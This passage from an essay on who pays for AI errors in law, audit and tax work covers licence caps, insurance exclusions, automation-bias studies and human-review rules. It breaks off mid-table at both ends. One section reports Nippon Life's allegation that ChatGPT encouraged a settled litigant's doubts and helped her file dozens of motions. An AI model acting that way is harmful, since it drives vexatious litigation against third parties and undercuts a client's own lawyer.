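| A bank that the auditor knew would use the accounts to decide on a particular loan | Only if the auditor's dealings with the bank also showed that it understood this | Yes | Yes, over a misstatement in the report | Probably |
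| An unnamed bank, where the auditor knew the company was seeking that loan | No | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| Someone who bought shares on the stock market | No | No | No | No |

Investors in American listed companies tend to sue under federal securities law. The most common claim requires them to prove something close to fraud. But under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought newly registered securities can sue an auditor whose report appeared in the registration documents. The auditor then has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts.

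### One faulty tool in many audits

None of these rules depends on whether a person or a program made the mistake. But an AI tool could make the problem larger, because the same fault can affect many audits at once.

Suppose a firm carries out 200 audits a year, and each has a 1% chance of an error that costs someone £10 million. The expected loss is £20 million a year (200 × 1% × £10 million). If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is below one in 10,000. If instead all 200 audits depend on one tool, with a 1% chance of a fault that causes the same loss in each, the expected loss is still £20 million, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing £2 billion, which could destroy the firm. This is an extreme case, because a real fault would do harm only where a company's accounts were also badly wrong and the auditor's other tests missed it.

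If the firm's central team approved the tool carelessly, breach would be easier to prove because every claimant could use the same test records and much the same expert evidence. In the United States, a firm found careless in one case may be unable to contest that finding in the next. Careful approval would likewise help the firm against every claimant. Causation would still differ between audits, because in some of them the remaining work might have caught the misstatement.

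Shared faults arguably strengthen Cardozo's case for limiting who may sue, since one careless decision might now lead to hundreds of claims. But the firm saves money on every audit that uses the tool and, unlike the lenders, can test it. The court in *Bily* thought sophisticated lenders could protect themselves, for example by hiring their own accountant. That protection is weaker if the second accountant uses the same software.

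A firm's position would become much worse once it knew about the fault. An auditor who keeps signing reports that rely on a tool that has already failed elsewhere in the firm may be reckless, not just careless. Under *Ultramares*, recklessness can support a fraud claim, which people can bring even if the auditor did not know they would use the report. A firm that finds a fault in one audit therefore has a strong financial reason to check the others at once.

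### When failing to use AI could be negligent

So far, professionals have erred by trusting AI too much, but a client might one day sue a professional for not using it at all.

The argument for such a claim goes back to *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no radio receivers, which would have brought them a weather warning in time. Only some tug owners had fitted receivers, so the owner could say that it had broken no custom of the trade. Hand replied, in a passage reprinted by Whitney, that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care is required.

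Snape reports that 69% of legal professionals in a 2026 industry survey used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Legal Tech Monitor's *Are you committing malpractice if you don't use AI* (2025) argues that the standard of care changes as law firms adopt a technology, and compares AI with cloud computing, which lawyers at first distrusted but later saw as the safer choice. Hart thinks claims over a failure to use AI are only a matter of time.

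The main reply is that *The T.J. Hooper* concerned tugs, and courts usually treat professionals differently. Mondaq's *Navigating the AI Revolution* explains that the law compares architects and engineers with competent peers, not with the best available technology. Following accepted practice is often enough to meet the standard of care, even if a safer method exists. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's highest court found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The court considered it decisive that the test was cheap and harmless. Few other courts have followed the decision.

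A client may not need *The T.J. Hooper*, though, because *Smith v. Lewis* already requires lawyers to find rules that "standard research techniques" would readily reveal. If AI search becomes a standard technique, a lawyer who misses a rule it would have found could be negligent under the ordinary test. The 69% figure does not show that AI search has become standard, since it includes people who use a chatbot only for emails.

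Causation would be the client's next difficulty. In New England Biz Law Update, the Rhode Island lawyer Brian Lamoureux doubts that a client could prove that a particular tool, given a particular prompt at a particular time, would have changed the outcome. Repeated tests might answer part of this objection. If the tool finds the missed authority in 80 of 100 attempts with sensible prompts, it would probably have found it for the lawyer too. But the client would have to test the version available at the time, which the developer may have retired. The client would also have to prove that the authority would have won the case.

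As of May 2026, Eileen Garczynski, who runs the EPIC survey, knew of no insurer that had seen a claim against a lawyer for not using AI. The first such claim to succeed is more likely to be about citation-checking software than about a drafting or research tool, because an expert can run the software on the filed brief to see what it would have caught. Even so, a lawyer who looked up every case by hand would have a complete defense.

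## Passing the loss to a supplier or an insurer

A law firm that has paid a fine or compensated a client for an AI error may want to recover the money from the company that made the tool. It will seldom get much, because the licence usually caps what the supplier owes. Many US states also bar negligence claims over a defective product that has caused only financial loss.

### A bid that was $1.95 million too low

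The best-known example of a licence cap predates language models. In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (Johnson, 2000), the Supreme Court of Washington state heard a dispute between Timberline and a construction contractor that used its software to prepare bids. Mortenson ordered a new version through a local dealer in July 1993 and used it that December to bid for work at a Seattle hospital. On the day of the bid, the program displayed the same error message 19 times, but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway. It won the job and then found that its price was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

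Timberline had known about a bug since May. An internal memo described the problems as "rather obscure", because they arose only when four conditions occurred together. Other customers had apparently had the same problem, and some received a newer version.

Mortenson sued for breach of warranty. The licence, printed on each disk pouch and inside the manuals, limited Timberline's liability to the licence fee and excluded lost profits and other knock-on losses. Mortenson argued that nobody at the company had seen it. The court held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the program, whether or not anyone had read them. It also held that the cap was not unfair enough to be unenforceable, because Mortenson was an experienced business buyer, such licences were normal in the industry, and a defect that came to light later could not make the clause unfair. Justice Sanders dissented, reasoning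 that the contract was complete when the dealer signed Mortenson's purchase order, so the licence that arrived with the disks was only a proposal to change it.

Most of this reasoning applies to language models, and some of it applies more strongly. A firm that subscribes to an AI tool usually accepts the terms before using it, which answers most of Sanders's objection. The court was also readier to enforce a cap on liability for an "innovative product", and suppliers of language models warn that their products make mistakes. Mortenson could point to a reproducible bug, but a lawyer who receives an invented citation may struggle to show that the tool was defective, because the supplier had warned that this might happen.

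American courts differ on when to enforce these exclusions, according to FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements*. English courts can reject an unreasonable cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population and led it to set a local tax too low. The courts refused to enforce a £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance.

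### What the licences say now

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT's plans for individuals in the United States and many other countries. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and does not promise accuracy. Users must "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness", with human review "as appropriate", before they use or share it. The terms cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A business that uses these plans must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues OpenAI over that use. OpenAI has separate terms for its business products, and large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap.

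Specialist suppliers protect themselves in much the same way. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and CoCounsel, the product used for the brief in *Farris*. The company's *AI Usage Policy* (2026) bars customers from using its AI to help give legal or tax advice "unless reviewed by a licensed or qualified professional". A lawyer who sends out an AI draft without reading it therefore breaks the supplier's contract as well as the profession's rules.

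The November 2023 version of Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) made the customer "solely responsible for the preparation, content, accuracy and review" of any output. It capped damages, including for negligence, at 12 months' charges for the service, and excluded tax penalties and indirect losses. The cap did not apply if Thomson Reuters had acted with reckless disregard for others' rights, which might help a customer who found a memo like Timberline's. But the exclusion of penalties and indirect losses had no such exception. Thomson Reuters updated its American terms in September 2026, according to its *Customer Contracting Hub*, so a firm should check which version governs its subscription.

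### Why suing in negligence seldom helps

A client harmed by an AI error has usually not agreed to a licence with the supplier, so the cap does not bind the client. But in many US states, the economic loss rule prevents someone who has lost only money because of a defective product from suing its maker in negligence or product liability. For example, a worker injured by a faulty machine can sue the manufacturer, but a factory that only loses sales when the machine stops has to rely on its contract.

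The usual justification is that businesses can bargain over financial risks in advance, and that financial losses from a single mistake can spread widely. Cardozo had a similar worry about accountants' liability to lenders.

Some states, including Illinois, make an exception for businesses that supply information to guide other people's transactions. A legal research company looks more like such a business than the maker of a general chatbot does, but either would argue that it sells a tool and leaves the advice to the professional. Even if the exception applied, a law firm suing as a customer would still be subject to the liability cap in its licence.

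### Why a calculation is easier to guarantee

Consumer tax software companies make promises that AI suppliers avoid. Under its *Accuracy* guarantee, TurboTax will repay any penalty or interest that a user pays because of a TurboTax calculation error, though the user still owes the tax. In its instructions for claims, TurboTax (2025) tells users to double-check their entries and to claim within 30 days of the first penalty notice.

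H&R Block's more detailed *accuracy of tax return calculations* guarantee covers up to $10,000 of penalties and interest on 2024 tax year returns if they are "due solely to an arithmetic error made by the Tax Program". It excludes mistakes in the user's information, unsupportable deductions and positions the user took on the return. The Busches, whose return was missing the decimal point in their mortgage interest, would probably have recovered nothing, because the company could have blamed their entry or their failure to review the return.

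These companies can afford the promise because a calculation has one right answer and ordinary software makes the same error each time it is given the same input. They can rerun a disputed return to see whether the program or the user caused the error, and send out a correction before many penalties build up. TurboTax expects users to file an amended return if it asks them to.

A legal draft has no single correct version. Its quality depends on facts the supplier never saw, and the lawyer may change it before filing. An error may also do far more harm than a tax penalty, because the same paragraph could go into an email or into a $200 million contract. H&R Block covers incorrect written advice, but only from its Tax Pro Review service, in which its own staff review the return.

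A supplier could offer a narrower guarantee for citations, since it can check mechanically whether a case exists. Suppose it promised to pay $500 for every invented case. If one citation in 1,000 were invented, the promise would cost 50 cents per citation, or $15 for a brief with 30. At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for one free version of ChatGPT, the same brief would cost about $986. Because the guarantee would cost much more for a tool that often invents cases, a supplier's willingness to offer it would give buyers some evidence that its tool rarely does. The guarantee would not cover real cases that the tool misdescribes, because those errors are harder to judge.

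### Suits against AI companies

No well-known judgment has made an AI company pay for a professional's false citation or tax error. In the most prominent American case over legal output, Nippon Life sued OpenAI over the help ChatGPT gave to Nippon's opponent, Graciela Dela Torre. She had settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that she had signed away the right. According to Nippon's complaint, she then turned to ChatGPT, which encouraged her doubts and helped her draft a motion to reopen the case. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that she went on to file 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help, and later brought a new lawsuit.

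In March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that it had interfered with a settlement, practised law without a licence and assisted an abuse of the court process (Nippon Life, 2026). Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person", and that Dela Torre was entitled to use it as a tool and was responsible for what she filed, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). Nippon replied that product liability law makes a tool's maker responsible for it, and that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model. The case was still pending in October, according to Kalish's *Nippon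 Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026).

Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's usefulness in legal work while calling it a mere predictor of words. But a tool such as a calculator can be useful without intending anything. Nippon's harder task is to prove that OpenAI itself meant to disrupt a settlement between two parties it didn't know.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the case as one about product design, because nothing in the system reliably separated legal information from legal practice. That describes what went wrong more naturally. However, Nippon's losses are mostly legal fees, so the economic loss rule might defeat a product claim even if the design was poor. The rule would not bar the Florida pastor's claim reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, because he is suing over a physical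 injury. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

A win for Nippon would do little to help a law firm that relied on a bad AI draft, because the firm would still have agreed to the licence and would still have had a professional duty to check the draft.

### What insurance covers

Professionals pass the loss to an insurer more often than to a supplier. A professional liability policy pays the damages a client wins for careless work, up to a limit, and usually the cost of defending the claim. An ordinary policy applies whether the lawyer relied on a chatbot or an old textbook.

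Some insurers have begun to change that. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those for professional errors. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Under it, a tax practice would have no cover for the machine-tool memo even if the partner had checked it carefully and missed one mistake. Few policies may include such an exclusion, though. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026, but those policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, and often exclude professional errors anyway.

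Most professional policies cover claims made during the policy year, regardless of when the mistake happened. A firm that accepts an AI exclusion at renewal may therefore lose cover for AI-assisted drafts it sent out two years earlier.

Insurers can also ask on the application form which AI tools a firm uses and whether a person reviews the output. A firm should describe what its staff actually do, because an American insurer may be able to cancel a policy over a materially false answer. If an insurer went further and made human review a condition of cover, the firm would be uninsured for unreviewed drafts, which are the most likely to cause a claim, and might be unable to pay the client.

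English solicitors have more protection. Their regulator sets minimum terms for their compulsory insurance, and insurers may exclude only what is on a fixed list, which does not include AI. They also cannot refuse a client's claim because the firm gave false answers when it applied for cover, though they can still charge careless firms higher premiums.

Lawyers' policies in the United States commonly exclude fines, penalties and court sanctions, and the English minimum terms also let insurers exclude fines and penalties. There is good reason to exclude sanctions, since a fine would deter very little if an insurer paid it. Some policies pay for a lawyer's defence in disciplinary proceedings, up to a smaller limit. Many policies also exclude the return of fees, so a firm would often have to pay for a refund like Deloitte Australia's itself.

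### Who pays in the end

Suppose the machine-tool maker has to pay its $18,900 tax penalty and spends another $21,100 correcting the return. It recovers the full $40,000 from its law firm. The firm pays the first $25,000 of any claim itself, and its AI tool costs $2,400 a year. The court also imposes a $5,000 sanction, and the IRS charges the $6,000 preparer penalty.

| Cost | Amount | The firm or its lawyers pay | The insurer pays |
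|---|---|---|---|
| The client's loss | $40,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Court sanction | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Preparer penalty | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Total | $51,000 | $36,000 | $15,000 |

The supplier would owe at most $2,400, less than 5% of the total, and probably nothing if its terms exclude penalties and indirect losses. If the claim were much larger, the insurer would pay most of the loss up to the policy limit and the firm would owe the rest. If the firm could not pay its share, the client would bear that part of the loss.

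### Whether suppliers should pay more

For a false citation, it makes sense to leave most of the loss with the professional. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute and knows whether the draft will go to a court, which the supplier usually doesn't know. If the supplier had to pay, some lawyers would check less, and every customer would pay a higher subscription to cover them. Mortenson also had reason to check, because it received 19 warnings before it submitted its bid.

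But Timberline had the internal memo about the bug. A supplier can see errors across thousands of customers and correct them all at once, whereas a sole practitioner may meet a fault only once and take it for bad luck. The professional also cannot easily find out that a supplier has changed the model behind a product, or that part of its database is out of date. If the supplier's liability is capped at one year's fees, it has little legal reason to spend money on finding such faults, although it may still fear losing customers.

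The fairest rule would place the loss on whoever could have found the error. Professionals would bear the loss from anything an ordinary check reveals, including invented cases. Suppliers would lose their liability cap if they failed to tell customers about a serious fault they knew of or a significant change to the product. Under that rule, Mortenson would have had a real claim against Timberline, though a court might have reduced the damages because Mortenson ignored the error messages.

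## What these rules show about making people answer for AI work

A rule that places the loss on whoever could have found an error gives that person a reason to look for it, but achieves little if they had no time to look or no means of finding it. The professions deal with this partly through signatures, licences and records. In other workplaces, the main safeguard is often just a rule that someone must review the AI's output. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that US policymakers are quickly making human review their default safeguard for AI in government.

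### What an ordinary workplace could copy

Suppose an AI agent approves suppliers' invoices for a large company, and clerks without professional licences review its decisions. The table lists five things a law firm has when it files a brief, with an assessment of whether the company could copy them.

| What the law firm has | What it adds | Could the company copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | The court knows whom to ask | Yes, by giving each batch of invoices to one clerk |
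| A signature | The signer has to decide whether to vouch for the work | Yes, if the clerk can refuse |
| A licence | An outside body can end a careless person's career | No |
| Records | Others can find out later what the reviewer checked | Yes, and cheaply |
| Someone with a reason to complain | Errors come to light | Partly |

Record-keeping is the easiest part of these rules to copy in other kinds of work, because software can log which documents a clerk opened before approving a payment. A log showing only that the clerk clicked "approve" would be worthless because, like a tax partner's note that somebody had reviewed the AI output, it wouldn't show what the reviewer looked at.

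Complaints are harder to arrange. A supplier will complain if it is underpaid, but it gains by keeping quiet about an overpayment, just as a taxpayer seldom complains about a deduction that is too large. The company can hire someone to look for errors as an opponent would. Recovery auditors already search companies' records for overpayments and keep a share of the money they recover.

The company has no equivalent of revoking a licence. It can dismiss a careless clerk, but the clerk may find a similar job elsewhere, and the manager who decides on the dismissal may have set the clerk an impossible workload. British financial regulators have a partial substitute for licensing. They approve the senior managers of banks, and can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This seems a better model for AI oversight than licensing clerks, because a senior manager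 can hire more reviewers or switch off the tool.

Requiring names and signatures takes almost no effort and might help with the "absence of a sense of responsibility" around AI that Giles Cuthbert, a specialist in AI ethics, describes in ICAEW's *How can accountants use AI ethically?* (2026). But a signature adds little if the signer cannot refuse, as with the associate in the Kansas patent case, who signed a brief he had no real power to question.

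### Judges who withdrew their orders

Federal judges sign their orders, and the losing side has good reason to read those orders closely. But judges serve for life unless Congress removes them, and litigants cannot sue them over a careless ruling. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey each withdrew an order after lawyers in the case pointed out errors. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, the errors included nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and made-up quotations.

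That October, both judges told Senator Chuck Grassley in letters that their staff had used AI. A law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and an intern for Neals had used ChatGPT. Both orders had gone out before the usual checks.

Neither judge appears to have been fined, suspended or reprimanded. Wingate told Grassley that a second clerk would now review every draft, with copies of the cited cases attached, and Neals put his AI policy in writing. Complaints and publicity thus led to much the same steps that courts have ordered law firms to take. The difference in treatment is still hard to defend, since a lawyer who filed the same errors might have had to pay thousands of dollars.

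More such errors seem likely. Williams reports that in a recent survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60% used at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research. David Kemp, who teaches at Rutgers Law School, calls stopping interns from using AI a "knee-jerk reaction" and would rather teach them when not to use it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. By contrast, a July 2025 policy from the High Court of Kerala, in India, bars district judges from using generative AI for decisions or legal reasoning but allows it for translation and administration if someone verifies the output, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

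### Checking every item or accepting an error rate

Under Wingate's new procedure, somebody checks every citation, as courts require of lawyers. Auditors can accept a tested error rate instead, as in the FRC's example of a tool that selects contracts for testing.

Checking every item makes sense when there are few items, one error can do serious harm, and the reviewer has something reliable to check against. A brief with 30 citations meets all three conditions. A firm can accept an error rate when there are many similar items, each too small to matter much alone, and the tool's tests resemble the real work. The tool also has to stay the same after the tests, and other procedures have to make up for some of what it misses.

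Williams explains why error rates are useful for judging document searches but not individual briefs. When software searches a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit, lawyers can estimate what share of the relevant documents it found. A brief is a single piece of writing, not a sample from a larger set, so no such measure applies to it. A firm could still estimate how often its tool goes wrong across 1,000 briefs, but a judge could not use that estimate to determine whether a particular brief is sound.

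Neither model alone suits agents that produce more than anyone can read. Suppose a company's agent handles 10,000 invoices a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 1,667 hours, a full day's work for 208 clerks. Checking 300 at random would take 50 hours. If the clerks find no errors in that sample, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, which allows for up to 100 wrong payments a day. That may be tolerable if a typical mistake costs $50. But if one payment sends $5 million to a fraudster, the sample has a 3% chance of including it.

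The company can combine the models. If 90 of the day's invoices involve large sums or new bank accounts, two clerks can check all 90 in a day while others sample the rest. Fixed rules, such as a limit on the amount, should pick out the 90, because if the agent decides which payments a person needs to see, nobody will see the ones it wrongly leaves out.

This combination probably suits agents whose actions are mostly small and reversible. It works less well for an agent that writes software or long contracts, because one line can cause most of the damage and no simple rule identifies that line. For such an agent, a company may have to assign narrower tasks or test the finished product, as researchers did with the tax programs that language models wrote.

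AI could also increase the total work of checking court filings, even if each filing contains fewer errors. Liu and colleagues expect the number of filings to grow as AI makes them cheaper to produce.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Both models depend on people noticing when a machine is wrong, and in experiments people often don't. The best evidence comes from medicine. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six fictitious cases in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group got sound suggestions, while the other got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

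According to Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, the physicians who received the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the planted errors lowered accuracy on the other three by about 23 points. The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better without AI. It does suggest that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect people from a convincing error.

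Experience helps people catch AI errors, but experienced people still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

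Reviewers also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for legal work, where more of the remaining errors are misreadings of real cases. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found this pattern with AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis.

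In a Wharton study, people answered 45.8% of questions correctly without AI, 71.0% when the AI they could consult was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, according to gentic.news' *Wharton Study*. They followed wrong answers 79.8% of the time. On these figures, people with AI would do better on average unless it was wrong more than about 64% of the time ((71.0 − 45.8) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5)). A company can therefore gain from AI even if its reviewers catch few errors, but a court will not excuse an invented case on the ground that AI improves briefs on average.

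The evidence on lawyers is thinner. In a University of Minnesota experiment, about 100 law students summarised a legal rule from five sources, and some of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that those with AI did 50% to 70% better, and later wrote better analysis even without it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains that all the students finally had 20 minutes to revise their memos with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

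The people who wrote the strong memos should have been best able to reject a bad suggestion, so this looks like a failure of review. But part of it may be chance, because people who score unusually well on one task tend to score closer to the average on the next. No group revised without AI for comparison.

Auditors can make the opposite mistake and trust AI too little. Researchers asked experienced auditors to write about their strongest or weakest skills, which often included technology. The auditors then assessed a client's overly optimistic valuation with advice from a specialist. The advice always reached the same sound conclusion, but the specialist had relied on AI either more or less heavily, according to the Illinois CPA Society (2026). Auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted good advice based on AI, Gies College of Business (2026) reports. A reviewer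 who rejects all AI output will catch every error but get no use from the tool, so a fair test has to measure how often people accept correct output as well as how often they reject wrong output.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants errors in a language model's drafts and measures how many practising lawyers, accountants or auditors catch. A firm could run one by planting false citations in drafts, much as the publisher in *Business Guides* seeded its directories, as long as it removed the false citations before filing. If reviewers caught 30 of 40 planted citations, their true catch rate would probably lie between 59% and 87%. The exercise might also keep reviewers alert. In a survey of 380 Indian law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often, though such self-reports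 are not very reliable.

Another approach is to steer people towards tasks that need less checking. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, or the general course alone. Judges trained on the assistant used it about four times as much as judges given the assistant and the general course. They used it more for improving text and less for open legal questions, where answers take a lot of work to verify. In a district with a typical share of these judges, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a 6.3% increase, and appeals fell slightly. The appeal rate is reassuring, but it is an incomplete measure of quality because people don't appeal over errors they haven't noticed.

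### Blame without control

If people are poor at catching machine errors, holding them responsible for every miss may be unfair. Elish (2019) makes the best-known argument of this kind in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the people who designed it.

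In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a vital tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They misread the situation, and all 228 people on board died. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that is by definition the pilot's.

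AI licences have a similar effect. If a supplier tells users in its licence terms to verify all output, it can describe any error that reaches a court as the user's failure to verify.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's own emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

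Most lawyers who file invented cases have a much better chance to prevent the error than those pilots had. Flight 447 crashed less than five minutes after the sensors froze, whereas Steven Howe spent six hours on his brief in *Farris* and could have looked up any case in it. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society cannot hold a machine accountable in the same way. The objection is strongest for people who lack the time, information or authority to prevent an error. A clerk who must clear 960 invoices in an eight-hour day has 30 seconds for each, and may lack all three.

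Professionals could lose some of their control too. Elish notes that skills fade when automation takes over. Herman reports in *AI in accountancy* that the Scottish accountancy body ICAS lists weaker training for junior staff among the risks of AI. A partner who never learned to research a tax question without AI may have the authority to reject a draft without knowing enough to see why they should.

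Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, makes a broader case against human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that requiring it makes faulty tools look acceptable. An agency that would not let an unreliable system decide who gets a benefit can adopt it once the rules put an official in charge of the final decision. The agency's managers and the system's supplier can then blame the official for mistakes. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers also tend to have tight schedules and many cases to review.

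This criticism is strongest when the reviewer has nothing to check the output against, as when an official reviews a prediction that someone will commit a crime. It applies less to a lawyer who can look up a case. Many professional tasks fall between these two, such as judging whether a contract is risky or whether a deduction will survive a challenge. For those tasks, Green's alternative is persuasive. It would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works, before the public reviewed and approved its plan. Audit firms already do some of this, without the public review, when they approve a tool for a stated use.

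### Whether checking cancels the saving

A reviewer with enough time to do the job properly is also expensive. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj argues that any time AI saves lawyers creates a matching need to verify its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. This is because models do not distinguish true statements from false ones, and lawyers owe strict duties of honesty. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj adds that as people trust AI more, its mistakes harm clients more and checking becomes more important.

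Suppose AI saves a lawyer five hours on a brief that cites 30 authorities. If checking each authority takes six minutes, the lawyer spends three hours checking and still saves two. The saving disappears if each check takes ten minutes, which is enough time to find a decision and confirm a quotation, but often not enough to read the whole decision.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on a Canadian legal website, objects that lawyers have always had to verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos. This answers the calculation if the five hours saved cover only writing, because the lawyer would have had to read the cases anyway and only the extra checking should be subtracted. For example, a lawyer who would have spent four of the ten minutes on each authority without AI spends three extra hours checking and still saves two. But if the five hours include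 reading the cases during research, the lawyer has to spend that reading time on the check after all, and Yuvaraj is right.

A British lawyer who disagreed in the comments on Slaw pointed out that an invented case can take longer to check than a real one, because the search never succeeds. Slaw also objects, correctly, that people make mistakes too. In the Vals study, the legal AI products scored 76% for the quality of their sources and the lawyers scored 68%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). But AI adds invented cases to the errors lawyers already had to correct, such as misreading a real case.

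Slaw criticizes Yuvaraj for having no measurements of how long checking takes, but offers none itself. Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* accepts that reviewing AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, but says newer evidence is shifting in AI's favour. Law Journal Newsletters noted in 2026 that checking takes little effort for low-stakes work but a lot for core legal work.

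Yuvaraj's paradox therefore describes some tasks well but is not a general law. Better checking tools would weaken it. If software cut the ten minutes to seven by confirming that the cases existed and the quotations matched, the lawyer would save an hour and a half. Lawyers also have a reason to skip the check when it takes too long. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still verify AI output because sanctions make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. This may be true once a lawyer counts the risk to their reputation and licence, but it is doubtful for fines alone, because courts seldom impose large ones.

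### Who else could answer

One alternative is to make the firm answer instead of the individual. The firm chooses the tools and sets the workload, so it can prevent errors that an overworked associate cannot. It can also better afford the loss. The main drawback, which Justice Scalia saw in *Pavelic*, is that lawyers may check less if someone else will pay. The choice makes no difference for solo practices, which made up half of Pfefferkorn's sample.

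Another option is to make suppliers pay more. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk and not a random glitch, which changes the analysis of who is liable. If suppliers can foresee invented cases, it could be reasonable to require them to design against this, for example by checking every citation against a database before showing it to the user. But since *Mata*, lawyers can foresee invented cases just as easily, so foreseeability supports making suppliers share the loss more than excusing the lawyer. Foreseeability also does little for a client whose loss came from a missing clause that neither side thought to look for.

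Under a safe harbour for documented checking, a professional who carried out a published list of checks and kept the records could not be punished if an error still got through. This would answer the complaint that "reasonable" is too vague, and would help sole practitioners most, because they would know when they had done enough. It would also reward professionals for keeping the records that make later investigation possible.

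People might do what the list required and stop thinking. This risk is smaller for citations, because a lawyer can't save a database copy of a case that doesn't exist, except in the rare case of a database error. For judgments about law or risk, a ticked box would be much weaker evidence. The list would also need regular updates. The safe harbour should protect the professional only from fines and discipline. A client who lost money through a careless error that the list did not cover should still be able to claim compensation.

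If responsibility follows control, firms should also answer for deadlines and workloads that make checking impossible, even if the reviewer was careless. A safe harbour could then protect professionals who did the required checks but missed something those checks could not reveal.

### European and Italian rules

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the supplier of an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since that October, puts its duties on the professional.

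| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
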